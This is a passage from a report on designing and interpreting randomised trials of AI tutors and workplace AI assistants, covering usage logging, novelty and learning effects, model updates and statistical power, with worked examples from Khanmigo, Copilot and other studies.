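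In the main experiment, the researchers randomly chose which of 216 teachers in Arlington, Texas, to offer a coach for a school year. In grades 3 to 6, pupils of the coached teachers practised for more than 25 minutes a week on average, and the offer raised scores by 0.17 SD. In grades 7 and 8, where the curriculum left less time and flexibility, pupils practised for about four minutes a week and the offer had no significant effect.

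In a smaller experiment in Nashville, researchers trained 47 teachers to run a week of review on Khan Academy before a state test. A lottery gave each pupil one of two topics to practise, and pupils took a quiz seven days later. Pupils with different topics could be in the same class, with the same teacher and the same enthusiasm for software. Practising a topic made no significant difference in classes that averaged less than five minutes of practice, but it raised scores by 0.27 SD in classes that averaged more than 50 minutes. However, scores on a short quiz so soon after practice are much easier to raise than scores on a year-end exam.

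Both experiments show that practice helped where pupils did a reasonable amount of it. They are weaker evidence that the low-practice classes would have gained as much if they had practised more, because the amount of practice was not randomly assigned. Arlington's older and younger pupils differ in more than how long they practised. The teachers who got pupils to practise a lot also believed in the programme from the start, set aside a fixed time for it and followed up with pupils who struggled, all of which could help pupils in ways other than increasing practice.

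The 0.17 may also include some of those other benefits. Over a 36-week year, 25 minutes a week adds up to 15 hours, which at the Stanford rates would produce a gain of between 0.07 and 0.13 SD. The comparison is rough, since the pupils and tests differed and average practice was somewhat above 25 minutes. But a coach who helps a teacher spot struggling pupils every week might well improve the ordinary lessons too, so a district that buys software licences without paying for coaches shouldn't expect a gain of 0.17 SD.

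### Two years with Khanmigo

Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, chats with pupils about the problem on their screen and is designed to ask questions and give hints instead of answers. Oreopoulos and Low tested it in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, in the 2024–25 and 2025–26 school years. In each school they randomly chose one or two of the three grades. Pupils in those grades who were behind in maths used Khan Academy with Khanmigo during the remedial sessions they already attended, in groups of about four to eight. The other grades continued their usual remedial maths.

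The trial removed most of the usual reasons for low use. The software was free to pupils, the sessions were compulsory and a member of staff was in the room. But pupils logged only about 30 minutes of practice a week, even though sessions were scheduled for 25 to 40 minutes a day. Schools cancelled or shortened sessions for assemblies, tests and staff absences, and pupils missed some. The average also includes pupils who had left the remedial classes.

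| | First year | Second year | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average practice by pupils in the chosen grades | 5.7 hours | 10.8 hours | |
| Effect of the offer on maths scores | 0.020 SD | 0.084 SD | 0.062 SD |
| 95 percent interval | −0.05 to 0.09 | 0.00 to 0.16 | −0.01 to 0.13 |
| Estimated effect on pupils attending the sessions | 0.024 SD | 0.142 SD | 0.089 SD |

The estimated effect quadrupled as practice doubled between the two years, but the difference in effect could easily be due to chance. The overall effect is similar to that of other maths software in large trials. Most schools also used software with the control group. In their ordinary remedial sessions, four schools used only software, ten combined it with other teaching and four used none, so the trial measured what the whole Khan Academy package added to that mixture.

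The trial can't separate Khanmigo's effect from that of the exercises, because pupils got both or neither. Oreopoulos and Low found a gain of 0.0072 SD per hour of practice, which falls between the Stanford estimates of 0.0047 and 0.0086 for Khan Academy without AI. They rightly conclude that the results can be explained without the AI tutor. But the interval around 0.0072 runs from about zero to 0.015, so a tutor that doubled the value of an hour's practice would fit the data as well as one that added nothing. The records of how pupils used Khanmigo are better evidence that its contribution was small.

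For 563 pupils in the second year, the researchers matched every message to the exercise the pupil was working on.

| Measure of use | Result |
|---|---|
| Pupils who ever sent Khanmigo a message | 96% |
| Share of practice days on which the median pupil sent a message | 33% |
| Share of exercise sessions with a mistake in which the median pupil sent a message | 17% |
| Share of messages containing a maths question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |

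How much pupils appear to use an AI tutor depends on the measure. In one Khanmigo log, 96 percent of pupils used the tutor, but the typical pupil asked for help only one time in six when an exercise went wrong. Of the messages pupils sent, 39 percent were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions and 24 percent were clicks on ready-made requests for help. Others said "idk", asked for the answer or had nothing to do with maths. The bare answers are hard to judge because a tutor's question invites a short answer.

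At the end of January 2026, halfway through the second year, Khan Academy made the chat window open by itself shortly after the page loaded, so pupils no longer had to click on an icon. The share of exercise sessions with a message didn't detectably change, which suggests that trouble finding the icon wasn't the main reason pupils were silent. Khan Academy has since redesigned Khanmigo to be active throughout practice, but the trial ended too early to test that version.

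*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026) reports an experiment in the same district that isolates the effect of the AI. More than 6,000 pupils practised on a maths platform called NUMI, and a lottery decided whether they had AI support or only the ordinary software. Pupils with AI worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions. Oreopoulos and Low, who describe the experiment as a companion to their own trial, say AI help made pupils more likely to get the next question right, but the gains on a short test a week later were small and imprecise. The tutor may well help pupils who talk to it, but the experiment doesn't establish by how much.

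### Working out the effect on users

In the second year of the Khanmigo trial, the estimated effect on pupils who attended the sessions was larger than the effect of offering them, because many pupils had left the sessions but Oreopoulos and Low kept these pupils in the results. Schools move pupils out of remedial maths once they catch up, and by the last term about 40 percent of the pupils in the analysis were no longer in the sessions.

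Dropping the pupils who left the sessions would have been a serious mistake. If Khanmigo works, it helps some pupils in the chosen grades catch up and leave, so those who remain are increasingly the ones it didn't help. The control group loses no one for that reason. Among pupils still in the sessions, those in the chosen grades had started each term 0.088 SD behind the control pupils, a statistically significant gap. When everyone stayed in the analysis, the gap was half as large and not significant.

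The better method is to keep everyone and then scale up the effect of the offer. The agency's trial shows why this works. Its caseworkers fall into three groups. Some would use an AI tool whether or not the agency offered the assistant, some wouldn't use one in either case, and the rest would use one only because of the offer. The offer makes no difference to the first two groups, provided that the assistant is about as good as the tools they would have found for themselves. The whole difference between treated and control teams therefore comes from the third group:

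effect of the offer = effect on users × (share using AI in treated teams − share using AI in control teams)

The difference in brackets is the size of the third group. Dividing both sides by it gives

effect on users = effect of the offer ÷ difference in use

If using the assistant raises a caseworker's results by 0.20 SD, and 40 percent of treated staff use it while nobody in the control teams uses AI, the effect of the offer is 0.20 × 0.40, or 0.08 SD. If 20 percent of control staff use a similar tool, the difference in use falls to 20 percentage points and the effect of the offer falls to 0.04 SD, even though the assistant helps each user just as much. An evaluator who logs use in both groups can recover the 0.20 SD by dividing 0.04 by the 20-point difference in use, but one who logs only the treated group would divide by 0.40 and report 0.10 SD.

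Besides the lottery, this calculation relies mainly on the assumption that the offer affects results only through the use of AI. It also assumes that nobody avoids AI because the agency offered it, and that treated staff using AI doesn't help or hinder the control teams.

The estimated effect on users also depends on what counts as use. Suppose the effect of the offer is 0.08 SD, no one in the control teams uses AI, 80 percent of treated staff have opened the assistant at least once and 40 percent use it every week. The effect on users is 0.10 SD if everyone who has opened the assistant counts as a user, and 0.20 SD if only weekly users count. The second figure is too high if people who use the assistant less than weekly get even a small benefit from it. The Khanmigo estimate has a similar problem, as Oreopoulos and Low acknowledge. They count pupils as participants only while they are in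 the sessions, so if pupils keep some of their gains after leaving, 0.142 overstates the effect on those attending.

The Khanmigo trial also shows how misleading the estimate can be when the main assumption clearly fails. Dividing the effect of the offer by the number of Khanmigo chats gives 0.040 SD for one extra chat a week, which is implausibly large for a chat in which the pupil sends about four messages on average. The offer also brought half an hour of practice a week, and this calculation counts all the benefit of that practice as an effect of the chats.

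Dividing the effect of the offer by the difference in use doesn't make weak evidence stronger. If the agency's estimate for the offer is 0.04 SD with an interval from −0.01 to 0.09, dividing by a difference in use of 0.20 gives 0.20 SD with an interval from −0.05 to 0.45. The estimate and its interval are both five times as large, so the estimate is no easier to distinguish from zero. If the agency later makes use compulsory, the new users will be people who saw no reason to use the assistant when it was optional, and they may gain less than the estimate suggests.

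Developers tend to prefer the larger number. In its own account of the Tennessee trial, Khan Academy uses 0.14 SD as its main figure and adds that this is a benefit beyond that of the other software control pupils used. For a head teacher who can keep pupils in the sessions all year, 0.14 is a reasonable best guess. A district planning for all the pupils it enrols should expect something nearer 0.06 to 0.08, though neither figure measures the effect of talking to Khanmigo.

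### Microsoft 365 Copilot at 66 firms

Low use is less of a problem with some workplace AI. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into the programs that office staff already use for email, meetings and documents. A six-month trial with 7,137 workers at 66 firms assigned access by lottery. In the second half of the trial, about 80 percent of the workers with access used it, and those users spent two fewer hours a week on email and worked less outside regular hours.

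If Copilot saved no time for the other 20 percent, and nobody in the control group had it, the average saving across everyone with access was 0.80 × 2, or about 1.6 hours a week. An employer buying licences for the whole staff should plan on that figure. When most people use a product, the effect of offering it is close to the effect on users, so it matters much less which one is reported.

The trial found no detectable change in how much work people did or in the mix of their tasks. Low use can't be the main reason, because 80 percent of the treated workers used Copilot. The reason may be that an individual can answer email faster but can't alone change how a team divides its work or how many meetings it holds. The trial gave Copilot to selected individuals, so it can't show what would happen if a whole department had it. The agency's plan to assign whole teams would come closer to testing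 that.

### Whether low use is the trial's fault

The argument over light use in the federal software study can arise after any trial that finds little effect and little use. Which side is right depends on why people used the product so little and whether the buyer could change that.

If half the caseworkers' accounts didn't work for the first two months, the low use comes from a problem with the trial that a later rollout could easily avoid. If caseworkers tried the assistant for a week and gave up because its summaries left out important facts, the low use is a finding about the product. Many cases fall in between. In Arlington's grades 7 and 8, the timetable left little room for Khan Academy, so the result is a good guide for schools with the same timetable but not for schools that could make room. In Tennessee, the schools had already provided time, supervision and free access, so the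 trial is probably not the reason pupils seldom asked Khanmigo for help. However, that result applies only to one chat-based version of the product, used by pupils who were behind in maths.

More use is not always better, either. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) found that human support increased pupils' engagement with an AI reading tutor. According to Oreopoulos and Low's summary of the experiment, pupils had used the program for only minutes a week, and their reading didn't improve when the human tutors got them to use it more. Barshay describes a randomised trial at the University of Maryland in which giving students an AI assistant lowered their grades. A developer who blames a disappointing result on low use is predicting that more use would have produced a better one, and somebody should test that prediction.

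The agency could test whether low use is limiting the benefit by dividing the 120 teams in its trial into three groups of 40. The first would have no assistant, the second would have the assistant with standard training, and the third would also have a coach and an hour set aside each week to work on files with the assistant. If the coached teams used the assistant much more and made more correct decisions, low use was limiting the benefit. If they used it more and did no better, the agency could stop worrying about use. Because the coach and the protected hour are extra help in themselves, this design would test whether they are worth paying for along with the assistant, but it would not isolate the value of each additional hour of use. With only 40 teams in each group, the trial would also be less able to detect small effects.

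### What the agency should log

The supplier will probably offer a dashboard showing how many people logged in each month. That figure is of little use on its own, as the 96 percent in Tennessee shows. The agency needs a usage record for every caseworker in the trial, including those who never use the assistant.

| What to log | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The date on which each person's account first worked, and any training attended | Separating people who couldn't use the assistant from people who didn't |
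| The share of each person's cases on which they used it | Comparing dosage fairly between people with many cases and people with few |
| Whether they sent each AI draft unchanged, edited it or discarded it | Judging fidelity |
| Whether they opened the original file before deciding | Finding out whether summaries are replacing the evidence |
| Use of any other AI tool, in both treated and control teams | Calculating the difference in use |
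| Outages and changes to the underlying model | Knowing which version the trial tested |
| A short reason from people who stop using it | Deciding whether low use is a fault of the trial or of the product |

Averages of these records can mislead. In Tennessee, pupils in the chosen grades averaged 1.7 chats with Khanmigo a week, but in a typical week about half of those who practised had no chats, and a few heavy users raised the average. The agency should report the median and the share of people who didn't use the product.

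The agency should survey both groups anonymously, with the same questions in the same words, because the assistant's log can't show what control staff do with chatbots on their phones. It should also tell staff that the evaluators will see individual usage records but managers won't. Caseworkers who think their manager is tracking their usage will open the assistant just to be seen using it, and the log will then overstate how much they rely on it.

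Someone should check the records in the first two weeks, while there is still time to fix broken accounts. If a team has working accounts and isn't using them, sending extra trainers would raise use, but the trial would then measure the combined effect of the assistant and the extra trainers. The agency should send them only if it's prepared to do the same for every reluctant team after it buys the product.

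## Deciding how long the study runs

During the agency's first month with the assistant, caseworkers may try harder than usual because the tool is new, which would make the results look better than they will a year later. Caseworkers will also have the least practice with it then, which makes the results look worse. A short trial can therefore overstate or understate the assistant's lasting effect, and there is some evidence of both problems in research on education technology.

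### Novelty

Richard Clark, an American education researcher, argued in 1983 that pupils learn from the teaching method, not from the machine that delivers it. He suggested that when classes with computers did better than ordinary classes, one reason could be a novelty effect. Pupils pay more attention to unfamiliar equipment and try harder with it, so they learn more for a while, but the gain shrinks as the equipment becomes familiar.

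Clark's main evidence for this was a review by James Kulik and two colleagues, which covered 51 evaluations of computer-based teaching in secondary schools. The average effect was 0.56 SD in studies lasting up to four weeks, 0.30 in studies of five to eight weeks and 0.20 in longer ones. *Effectiveness of Computer-Based Instruction* (Kulik and Kulik, 1991) covered 254 studies and again found larger effects in the short ones.

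Short studies don't always find larger effects. *Effectiveness of Computer-based College Teaching* (Kulik, Kulik and Cohen, 1980) reviewed 59 evaluations at colleges, and Clark acknowledged that the short ones did no better. He thought computers might be less of a novelty to college students. *The Comparative Effectiveness of Web-Based and Classroom Instruction* found almost the opposite pattern in job training, where web-based courses were 14 percent better than classroom courses at teaching factual knowledge when the courses were long and trainees had some control over them.

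Even in schools, novelty is only one possible reason for the pattern. The reviews compared different studies, and short studies differ from long ones in many ways. In a two-week study, the researcher can be in the room to make sure every pupil uses the program, and can test exactly what the program taught. In a year-long study, pupils miss lessons, some lessons are cancelled, and the final test is usually a broad exam. Short studies are also cheap, so a researcher with a disappointing result loses less by never publishing it. Researchers need to follow the same people over time to show that novelty is wearing off.

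### Learning to use the product

The best evidence that early results can be too low comes from a trial of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I, a complete course with textbook lessons three days a week and adaptive software on the other two. John Pane and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, published the main results in 2014. *Mastery Learning in Practice* (Israni, Sales and Pane, 2018) describes the trial, which included 73 high schools and 74 middle schools in seven US states. The researchers paired similar schools and randomly chose one of each pair to use the course, while the other kept its existing algebra lessons. Each school took part for two years, with new pupils in the second year.

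| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| High schools | −0.06 SD (p = .46) | +0.21 SD (p = .04) |
| Middle schools | Close to zero, not significant | About +0.2 SD, not significant |

The high school figures come from the What Works Clearinghouse's *Cognitive Tutor* (2016). Intervals calculated from their p-values run from roughly −0.22 to 0.10 in the first year and from 0.01 to 0.41 in the second. The middle school estimate for the second year was about as large as the high school one but was not statistically significant. *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra One Implemented at Scale*, a summary by IES, which funded the trial, suggests that the sample may have been too small.

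The second-year gain is open to some doubt. The What Works Clearinghouse's *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I at Scale* (2026) gives the trial its top rating for design but lists no significant effect in either year. The clearinghouse required a p-value below .025 because the researchers had tested two groups of high school pupils, and the second-year result did not meet that threshold.

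*The Effect of an Intelligent Tutor on Performance on Specific Posttest Problems*, by Sales, Prihar and colleagues, gives better evidence that the effect changed. It analysed pupils' answers to each of the 32 test questions. In high schools, the estimated effect was higher in the second year on every question, and the average difference between the years was statistically significant. In the first year, pupils on the course did noticeably worse than the control group on several questions about rearranging algebraic expressions, but by the second year that deficit had gone. If the trial had stopped after one year, the course would have looked useless or slightly harmful.

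The second-year pupils were as new to the software as the first-year pupils had been, so only the teachers and schools had experience that could help. Yet Israni and colleagues found, in logs from 18 of the high schools, that the median pupil's time on the software fell from 33.5 hours in the first year to 23.8 in the second, and the number of problems attempted fell from 309 to 228. Schools in Texas, Michigan and Kentucky asked for customised versions with the topics in a different order, often to suit state standards or test dates. Teachers also moved pupils on more often before they had mastered a topic, which Israni and colleagues estimate probably lowered scores.

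In the second year, schools used the software less, followed its design less closely and got better results. Perhaps teachers had learned which pupils gained most from it, as Israni and colleagues suggest. Or perhaps the first year went badly because teachers were also working from an unfamiliar textbook on the other three days, and in the second year they returned to normal teaching with some useful software added. The logs don't show which explanation is right, but given these results, the agency can't assume that pupils benefit less when use falls.

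In the federal software study, a second year helped only in algebra. But users may have more to learn with AI than with a maths program, because their results depend on what they ask for and how well they judge the answers. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees expected a complete beginner to gain little from generative AI at first, but perhaps a good deal after six months of practice.

### Telling novelty from learning

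Novelty and inexperience can cancel each other out. In this invented example, the assistant's effect is the number of extra correct decisions per caseworker per week.

| Month | Gain from extra effort while the tool is new | Gain from skill with the tool | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 12 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A one-month trial would get the right answer by luck. If caseworkers never became more skilled, the first month would look the same, but the effect after a year would be only 0.2. No amount of data from the first month could distinguish these two assistants.

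The simplest remedy is to plot use and the effect over time. Weekly figures will fluctuate, so four-week averages are easier to read. Like the main analysis, the plot should include everyone in the teams that received the assistant, not only active users.

Unlike the plot alone, staggered start dates can separate the effects of experience from those of anything else that happens during the year, such as an update to the assistant. Suppose a lottery assigns 30 of the agency's teams to get the assistant in January, another 30 to get it in April, and the remaining 60 to be the control group until the following January.

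| What the agency sees | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Use and effect both fall in each group's third month | Novelty is wearing off, or staff have found faults in the assistant |
| The effect rises in each group's third month, whatever happens to use | Staff are learning to use it well |
| The effect changes in both groups in the same calendar month | An update, or a change in the cases or in what control staff use |

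In June, the January teams and the April teams have the same version of the assistant but different amounts of experience, so a difference between their results suggests an effect of experience. The April teams in June have as much experience as the January teams had in March, so a difference between those results suggests an effect of something that changed between March and June. With 30 teams in each group, only large differences will be clear.

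Testing people after the tool is removed shows what they have kept, as when Contractor and Reyes retested students a week later. The agency already plans such a test, the exercise without AI. If the teams that had the assistant do better on it after a year, their staff have learned something about casework, and if they do no better, the benefit depends on having the assistant. People who have just lost a familiar tool may be slow for a while, so the agency should let them practise on a few files first.

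### When the product changes during the trial

Unlike a printed textbook, an AI system can change during a trial, because its supplier can update it without notice. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees was planning a study when the chosen model began refusing more requests after an update, and the researchers could no longer get the earlier version.

How much an update harms the trial depends on which teams get it. If half the treated teams have the new version in May and half have the old one, differences between teams may come from the software, and the trial no longer tests one product. If every treated team switches on the same day, the comparison with the control group is still fair, but it measures the effect of a changing product. For example, if the assistant has an effect of 0.05 SD for four months and 0.20 SD for the next two, the six-month average is 0.10 SD, which isn't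 the effect of either version.

The agency could ask the supplier to keep one version of the assistant fixed throughout the trial. That makes the result easy to interpret, but that version may no longer be on sale by the time the agency publishes. Fixing the version can also make the assistant look worse than it would in ordinary use, because the control teams' own chatbots will keep improving. A fixed version is most useful in a short study of a specific question, such as whether a particular model makes staff miss facts in a file.

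For a year-long trial, it is usually better to allow updates, give them to every treated team on the same day, and log the date and version number. Caseworkers will also receive updates after a purchase, so allowing them makes the result closer to what the agency is buying. Since suppliers don't announce every change, the agency should also run the same 100 old files through the assistant every week and compare the summaries. A sudden change in length, errors or refusals would show that the assistant had changed, even if the version number stayed the same.

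Researchers could also run short trials repeatedly, so that they always have a recent result. A 2026 evaluation of a science tutor shows how quickly they can produce one, and what they give up by keeping the trial short.

### Four-week trials of an AI science tutor

Medly is an AI tutor that gives English pupils practice questions for their GCSEs, the exams they take at about 16, and marks their written answers against the exam boards' criteria. Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026) report "micro-randomised trials" in *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*. Teachers run these small trials in their own classes, while an online platform handles the random assignment and the analysis. Medly commissioned and paid for the evaluation.

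The trials covered one topic each in biology, chemistry and physics, which pupils aged about 13 to 15 had already studied in class. The platform randomly assigned each pupil either to do one Medly activity a week for four weeks or to spend the same 30 minutes a week revising the topic with anything except Medly. The treated pupils therefore got no extra time, and the comparison was fairly demanding because some control pupils used other revision websites.

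Of the 929 pupils who took the first test, 644 took the second. After adjustment for first-test scores, the average was 13.95 marks out of 35 for pupils with Medly and 11.39 for the control group. The difference is 0.33 SD, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.48. The estimates were 0.31 in physics, 0.32 in chemistry and 0.52 in biology, but this is not good evidence that the effect differed by subject.

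An effect of 0.33 SD is large for about two hours of practice, but the test had only five questions, all on the topic that pupils had just revised. A gain of that size is unlikely in the GCSE itself. AI marked the answers and the class teacher checked them, which is less reliable than marking by an outsider who doesn't know which pupils used Medly.

Dropout is also a serious problem. The trials lost 28 percent of the Medly group and 33 percent of the control group. If the missing Medly pupils would have scored 0.4 SD below those who stayed, and the missing control pupils would have scored the same as those who stayed, dropout alone would produce an apparent effect of 0.11 SD. The gap in the Medly group would have to be about 1.2 SD, even after adjusting for the first test, to produce the whole 0.33 SD effect. So dropout could easily have inflated the estimate, but it probably doesn't account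 for all of it.

Four weeks is also within the range of study lengths where the Kuliks found the largest effects, and a single test at the end can't show whether pupils were trying harder because Medly was new. Medly recruited schools that were already using its platform, which might have reduced the novelty but may also have brought in teachers who liked the product. Harrison and colleagues call their result preliminary, and it is best treated as a good reason to run another trial.

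They intend each trial to record the software version and how teachers used it, and later trials to test whether the effect recurs with new pupils and new versions. They point out that an update doesn't make all earlier evidence worthless, since a tutor can get a new model while keeping its basic method of practice and feedback.

Repeating the trial has limits, though. If a second trial of the same size followed an update, the two estimates would have to differ by about 0.21 SD for the difference to be statistically significant. Most updates probably change the effect by much less than that. If every trial recruits new users and follows them for four weeks, even 20 trials won't measure the effect on people who have used the product for a year. Some of the repeated trials should therefore measure the same people again.

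### Staff and calendars

Running trials more often takes people as well as money. Four people worked for more than a year on an eight-week trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work, one of the trial's organisers wrote in a February 2026 post for METR. The project took that long mostly because they had to design and pilot the tasks, get ethical approval and recruit participants. AI companies released four leading models while the trial was running.

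The trial cost $1.9 million, but the organiser thought skilled staff, especially people who can run operations well, were harder to find than funding. Most of the costs were fixed, so adding another model would have been fairly simple. The post proposes thorough trials about every six months, with quicker tests of each new model in between. It also raises the idea of a continuous trial that keeps recruiting participants as new models come out.

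A public agency can't copy all of this, but it could test the next version of the assistant within weeks if it keeps its evaluators, trained assessors, marking rules and data connections after the first trial.

### A timetable for the agency

The agency's trial could run for a calendar year, with staggered starts in January and April.

| When | What the agency measures | What the result can show |
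|---|---|---|
| October to December, before the trial | Correct decisions in all 120 teams | How the teams perform normally, and whether the assessors agree with each other |
| January | Use of the assistant in the first 30 teams | Whether accounts work and staff try it, but not whether it is worth buying |
| March | Correct decisions in the January teams and the control teams | The early effect, with novelty and inexperience mixed together |
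| June | Correct decisions in the January, April and control teams | Whether more experienced teams gain more, and whether results have changed since March for teams with equal experience |
| July to December | Correct decisions in all 60 teams with the assistant and all 60 without it | The effect once every team has had at least three months' practice (main result) |
| The following January, before the control teams get the assistant | An exercise without AI for a random sample from every group | Whether a year with the assistant has changed what staff can do alone |

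Before the trial begins, the agency should name July to December as the main period. If it can declare success in March, June or December, whichever looks best, the 5 percent risk of finding a significant effect when there is none roughly doubles. The agency can still stop the trial early if the assistant is causing harm, such as a rise in wrongful refusals, but it should write down beforehand how large a rise would justify stopping.

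If the supplier launches a very different assistant in September, the agency should give it to all 60 teams on the same day and report the months before and after separately. The results for the new version will then cover only about three months and come from staff who already know how to work with AI. Once the control teams have the assistant too, the agency can test later versions by randomly choosing which teams get each update first.

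## Working out how many people and groups are needed

The agency's main comparison is between 60 teams with the assistant and 60 teams without it, a total of 2,400 caseworkers. That may not be enough. The median trial in Lortie-Forgues and Inglis's review had 2,386 pupils, and many trials of that size were too imprecise to show whether a programme was useful.

### Trials that can't give an answer

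The review covers 141 trials with 1.2 million pupils. The EEF in England and the National Center for Education Evaluation in the United States commissioned the trials and publish every result, so unpublished failures haven't inflated the average effect of 0.06 SD. The 95 percent intervals were 0.30 SD wide on average, five times the average effect. A trial with an average effect and an interval of average width would have an interval from −0.09 to 0.21 SD, which ranges from slight harm to a very good result.

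To decide which trials were uninformative, Lortie-Forgues and Inglis calculated a Bayes factor for each one, which is how many times more likely the trial's result would be if the programme worked than if it had no effect. The calculation depends on how large the effects of working programmes tend to be. They assumed that most are between zero and about 0.40 SD, with small effects more common than large ones (the upper half of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.20). They counted a Bayes factor above 3 as evidence that the programme works, one below 1/3 as evidence that it has no effect, and anything in between as uninformative.

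By this test, 40 percent of the trials were uninformative, 38 percent favoured no effect and 23 percent favoured an effect. Applying the test to three trials with different intervals shows how it works.

| Trial | Estimate and interval | Bayes factor | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical small trial | 0.00 (−0.25 to 0.25) | 0.54 | Uninformative |
| Hypothetical very large trial | 0.01 (−0.02 to 0.04) | 0.14 | No effect |
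| Embedding Formative Assessment | 0.10 (−0.01 to 0.21) | 2.3 | Uninformative |

The result for Embedding Formative Assessment is more than twice as likely if the programme works as if it doesn't, so it is some evidence that the programme works. A head teacher could reasonably act on it if the programme were cheap. The verdict of "no effect" for the very large trial also needs care, because its interval includes 0.04 SD, and even a benefit that small could be worthwhile if the product costs almost nothing.

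Nevill replied for the EEF that all its trials are informative under a more helpful definition. The trials also collect information on costs, how schools carried out the programme and outcomes besides attainment. And since the control group is usually taught in some other way, a finding of no difference may mean that both approaches worked equally well. These are fair points about what else a trial can offer. But when the interval includes both a useful gain and a loss, a school still can't tell whether the programme raises attainment, which was the main question.

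Nevill is more persuasive about the cost of making trials more precise. She estimates that detecting an effect of 0.05 SD would take more than 800 schools, even if earlier test scores explained half of the variation in results. An average EEF trial already costs about £500,000, and spending the budget on a few very large trials would leave most programmes untested. Sam Sims, an education researcher, argued that larger trials are feasible and affordable, but Lortie‐Forgues and Inglis doubted this. Nevill also wrote that EEF trials had been growing in size, but Sims and colleagues later found no appreciable improvement in the trials' precision up to 2025.

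Sims and colleagues suggest using outcomes closer to what a programme teaches. Typical effects are 0.17 SD on narrow tests and 0.10 SD on broad ones. The sample a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so using a narrow test would cut the sample by about two thirds. A narrow outcome based on letters wouldn't suit the agency, because it needs to know about correct decisions.

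### Why small studies exaggerate when they succeed

In a trial with an interval 0.30 SD wide, an estimate has to be at least 0.15 to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.06, any significant benefit the trial finds is therefore at least two and a half times the true effect. About 12 percent of such trials would find a significant benefit, and their estimates would average 0.19 SD. Nearly all the others would report no significant effect. The average across all the trials would still be right, but anyone who looked only at the trials that found a significant benefit would think the programme was three times as effective as it is.

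Sims, Anders and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying “Promising Trials Bias” in Randomized Controlled Trials in Education*, measured this exaggeration in 22 trials that the EEF had called promising. For each trial, they took a plausible true effect from other evidence, such as the typical effect of programmes for the same subject and age group. They simulated many repeats of the trial, with random errors as large as those in the original, and kept only the repeats that would have been called promising. The estimates in those repeats were on average at least 52 percent larger than the assumed true effect.

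The exact figure depends on the assumed effects and the threshold. The EEF has no fixed cut-off, but in practice it seemed to treat results with a p-value below about .11 as promising. The usual threshold of .05 would have made the exaggeration in the same trials worse, because only the more extreme estimates would have passed.

The EEF often pays for a second, larger trial of a promising programme, and the effect often shrinks. The first estimate was probably too high, so the effect would shrink on average even if every school did exactly what the first schools had done. People tend to blame the schools in the second trial for carrying out the programme less carefully, and that may be part of the reason.

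Researchers who believe the inflated estimates then plan their own studies around them. A trial designed to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.40 SD has about a 7 percent chance of finding a significant result if the true effect is 0.06 SD. In *A chain as strong as its strongest link?*, Gelman (2023) describes this as a feedback loop in which small studies produce unrealistic hopes and then disappointment. He adds that studies without random assignment exaggerate effects in the same way if researchers select results for significance.

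Many experiments on AI and learning are small enough for this to matter. Contractor and Reyes list a trial with 187 dental students in Wuhan, where a week of ChatGPT alongside training videos raised scores on an unassisted practical test by 0.67 SD. They also list an experiment with 69 German university students learning to program, where the estimate was 0.42 SD, just short of the roughly 0.47 SD needed for significance with that many people. Counting the German result as a failure would mean discarding an estimate seven times the average in large school trials. But a reader who kept only the significant results would tend to select estimates that chance had pushed upward.

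### The smallest effect a trial can detect

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a trial has a good chance, usually 80 percent, of detecting. It is about 2.8 times the standard error. An estimate is significant at the usual threshold if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly that large, the estimate would fall below the threshold half the time. For the estimate to reach the threshold 80 percent of the time, the true effect has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, or about 2.8 in total.

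The standard error depends on how many teams there are, how many people are in each and how much teams differ. Suppose a trial has J teams of n people, and the assistant goes to a share P of the teams. Let r be the share of the variation in results that lies between teams, as opposed to between people on the same team. Then

minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × √[(r + (1 − r)/n) / (P(1 − P)J)]

The top of the fraction is the variance of a team's average, in squared SDs. Adding people to each team averages out the differences between individuals, so (1 − r)/n gets smaller. But a good manager or an easy caseload affects the whole team, so r stays the same however many people the team has, and only adding more teams can average out those effects.

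For the agency, J is 120, n is 20 and P is 0.5. If a tenth of the variation lies between teams, the top of the fraction is 0.10 + 0.90/20, or 0.145, and the bottom is 0.25 × 120, or 30. The standard error is √(0.145/30), or 0.07 SD, and the minimum detectable effect is 0.19 SD.

That is a poor match for the effect the agency should plan for. Without its own estimate, the agency might cautiously assume 0.08 SD, the top of the range that Oreopoulos and Low found for Khanmigo over a school year. An effect of that size would be well worth having. If the number of correct decisions a caseworker makes each week has a standard deviation of 2.5, the effect adds 0.2 correct decisions per person, or 480 a week across the agency. Each caseworker makes about 10.7 correct decisions a week, so this equals the output of about 45 more caseworkers.

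The planned trial would have only about a 21 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size. To raise the chance to 80 percent, the agency would need about 710 teams, or 14,200 caseworkers. Making the existing teams bigger wouldn't be enough, because even with a million people in each of the 120 teams, the minimum detectable effect would be 0.16 SD.

These figures depend heavily on r, which the agency can estimate from last year's case records. The minimum detectable effect is 0.16 SD if r is 0.05 and 0.25 SD if r is 0.20. The share of teams with the assistant matters less. Giving it to 30 teams instead of 60 would halve the number of licences and raise the minimum detectable effect only from 0.19 to 0.22 SD. Some proposed guidelines for AI trials recommend a stricter significance threshold. With a threshold of 1 percent instead of 5 percent, the agency would need about 50 percent more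 teams.

Comparisons between parts of the trial are even less sensitive. If the agency splits its teams into three groups of 40 to test whether coaching helps, the minimum detectable effect between any two groups is 0.24 SD. Between the 30 teams that start in January and the 30 that start in April, it is 0.28 SD.

An analyst who ignored the teams and treated the 2,400 caseworkers as independent would calculate a minimum detectable effect of 0.11 SD, which makes the trial look much more sensitive than it is. With r at 0.10, those caseworkers provide about as much information as 830 independent caseworkers. The analyst's confidence intervals would be too narrow, and an assistant with no effect would produce a "significant" result about 25 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

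### Getting more from 120 teams
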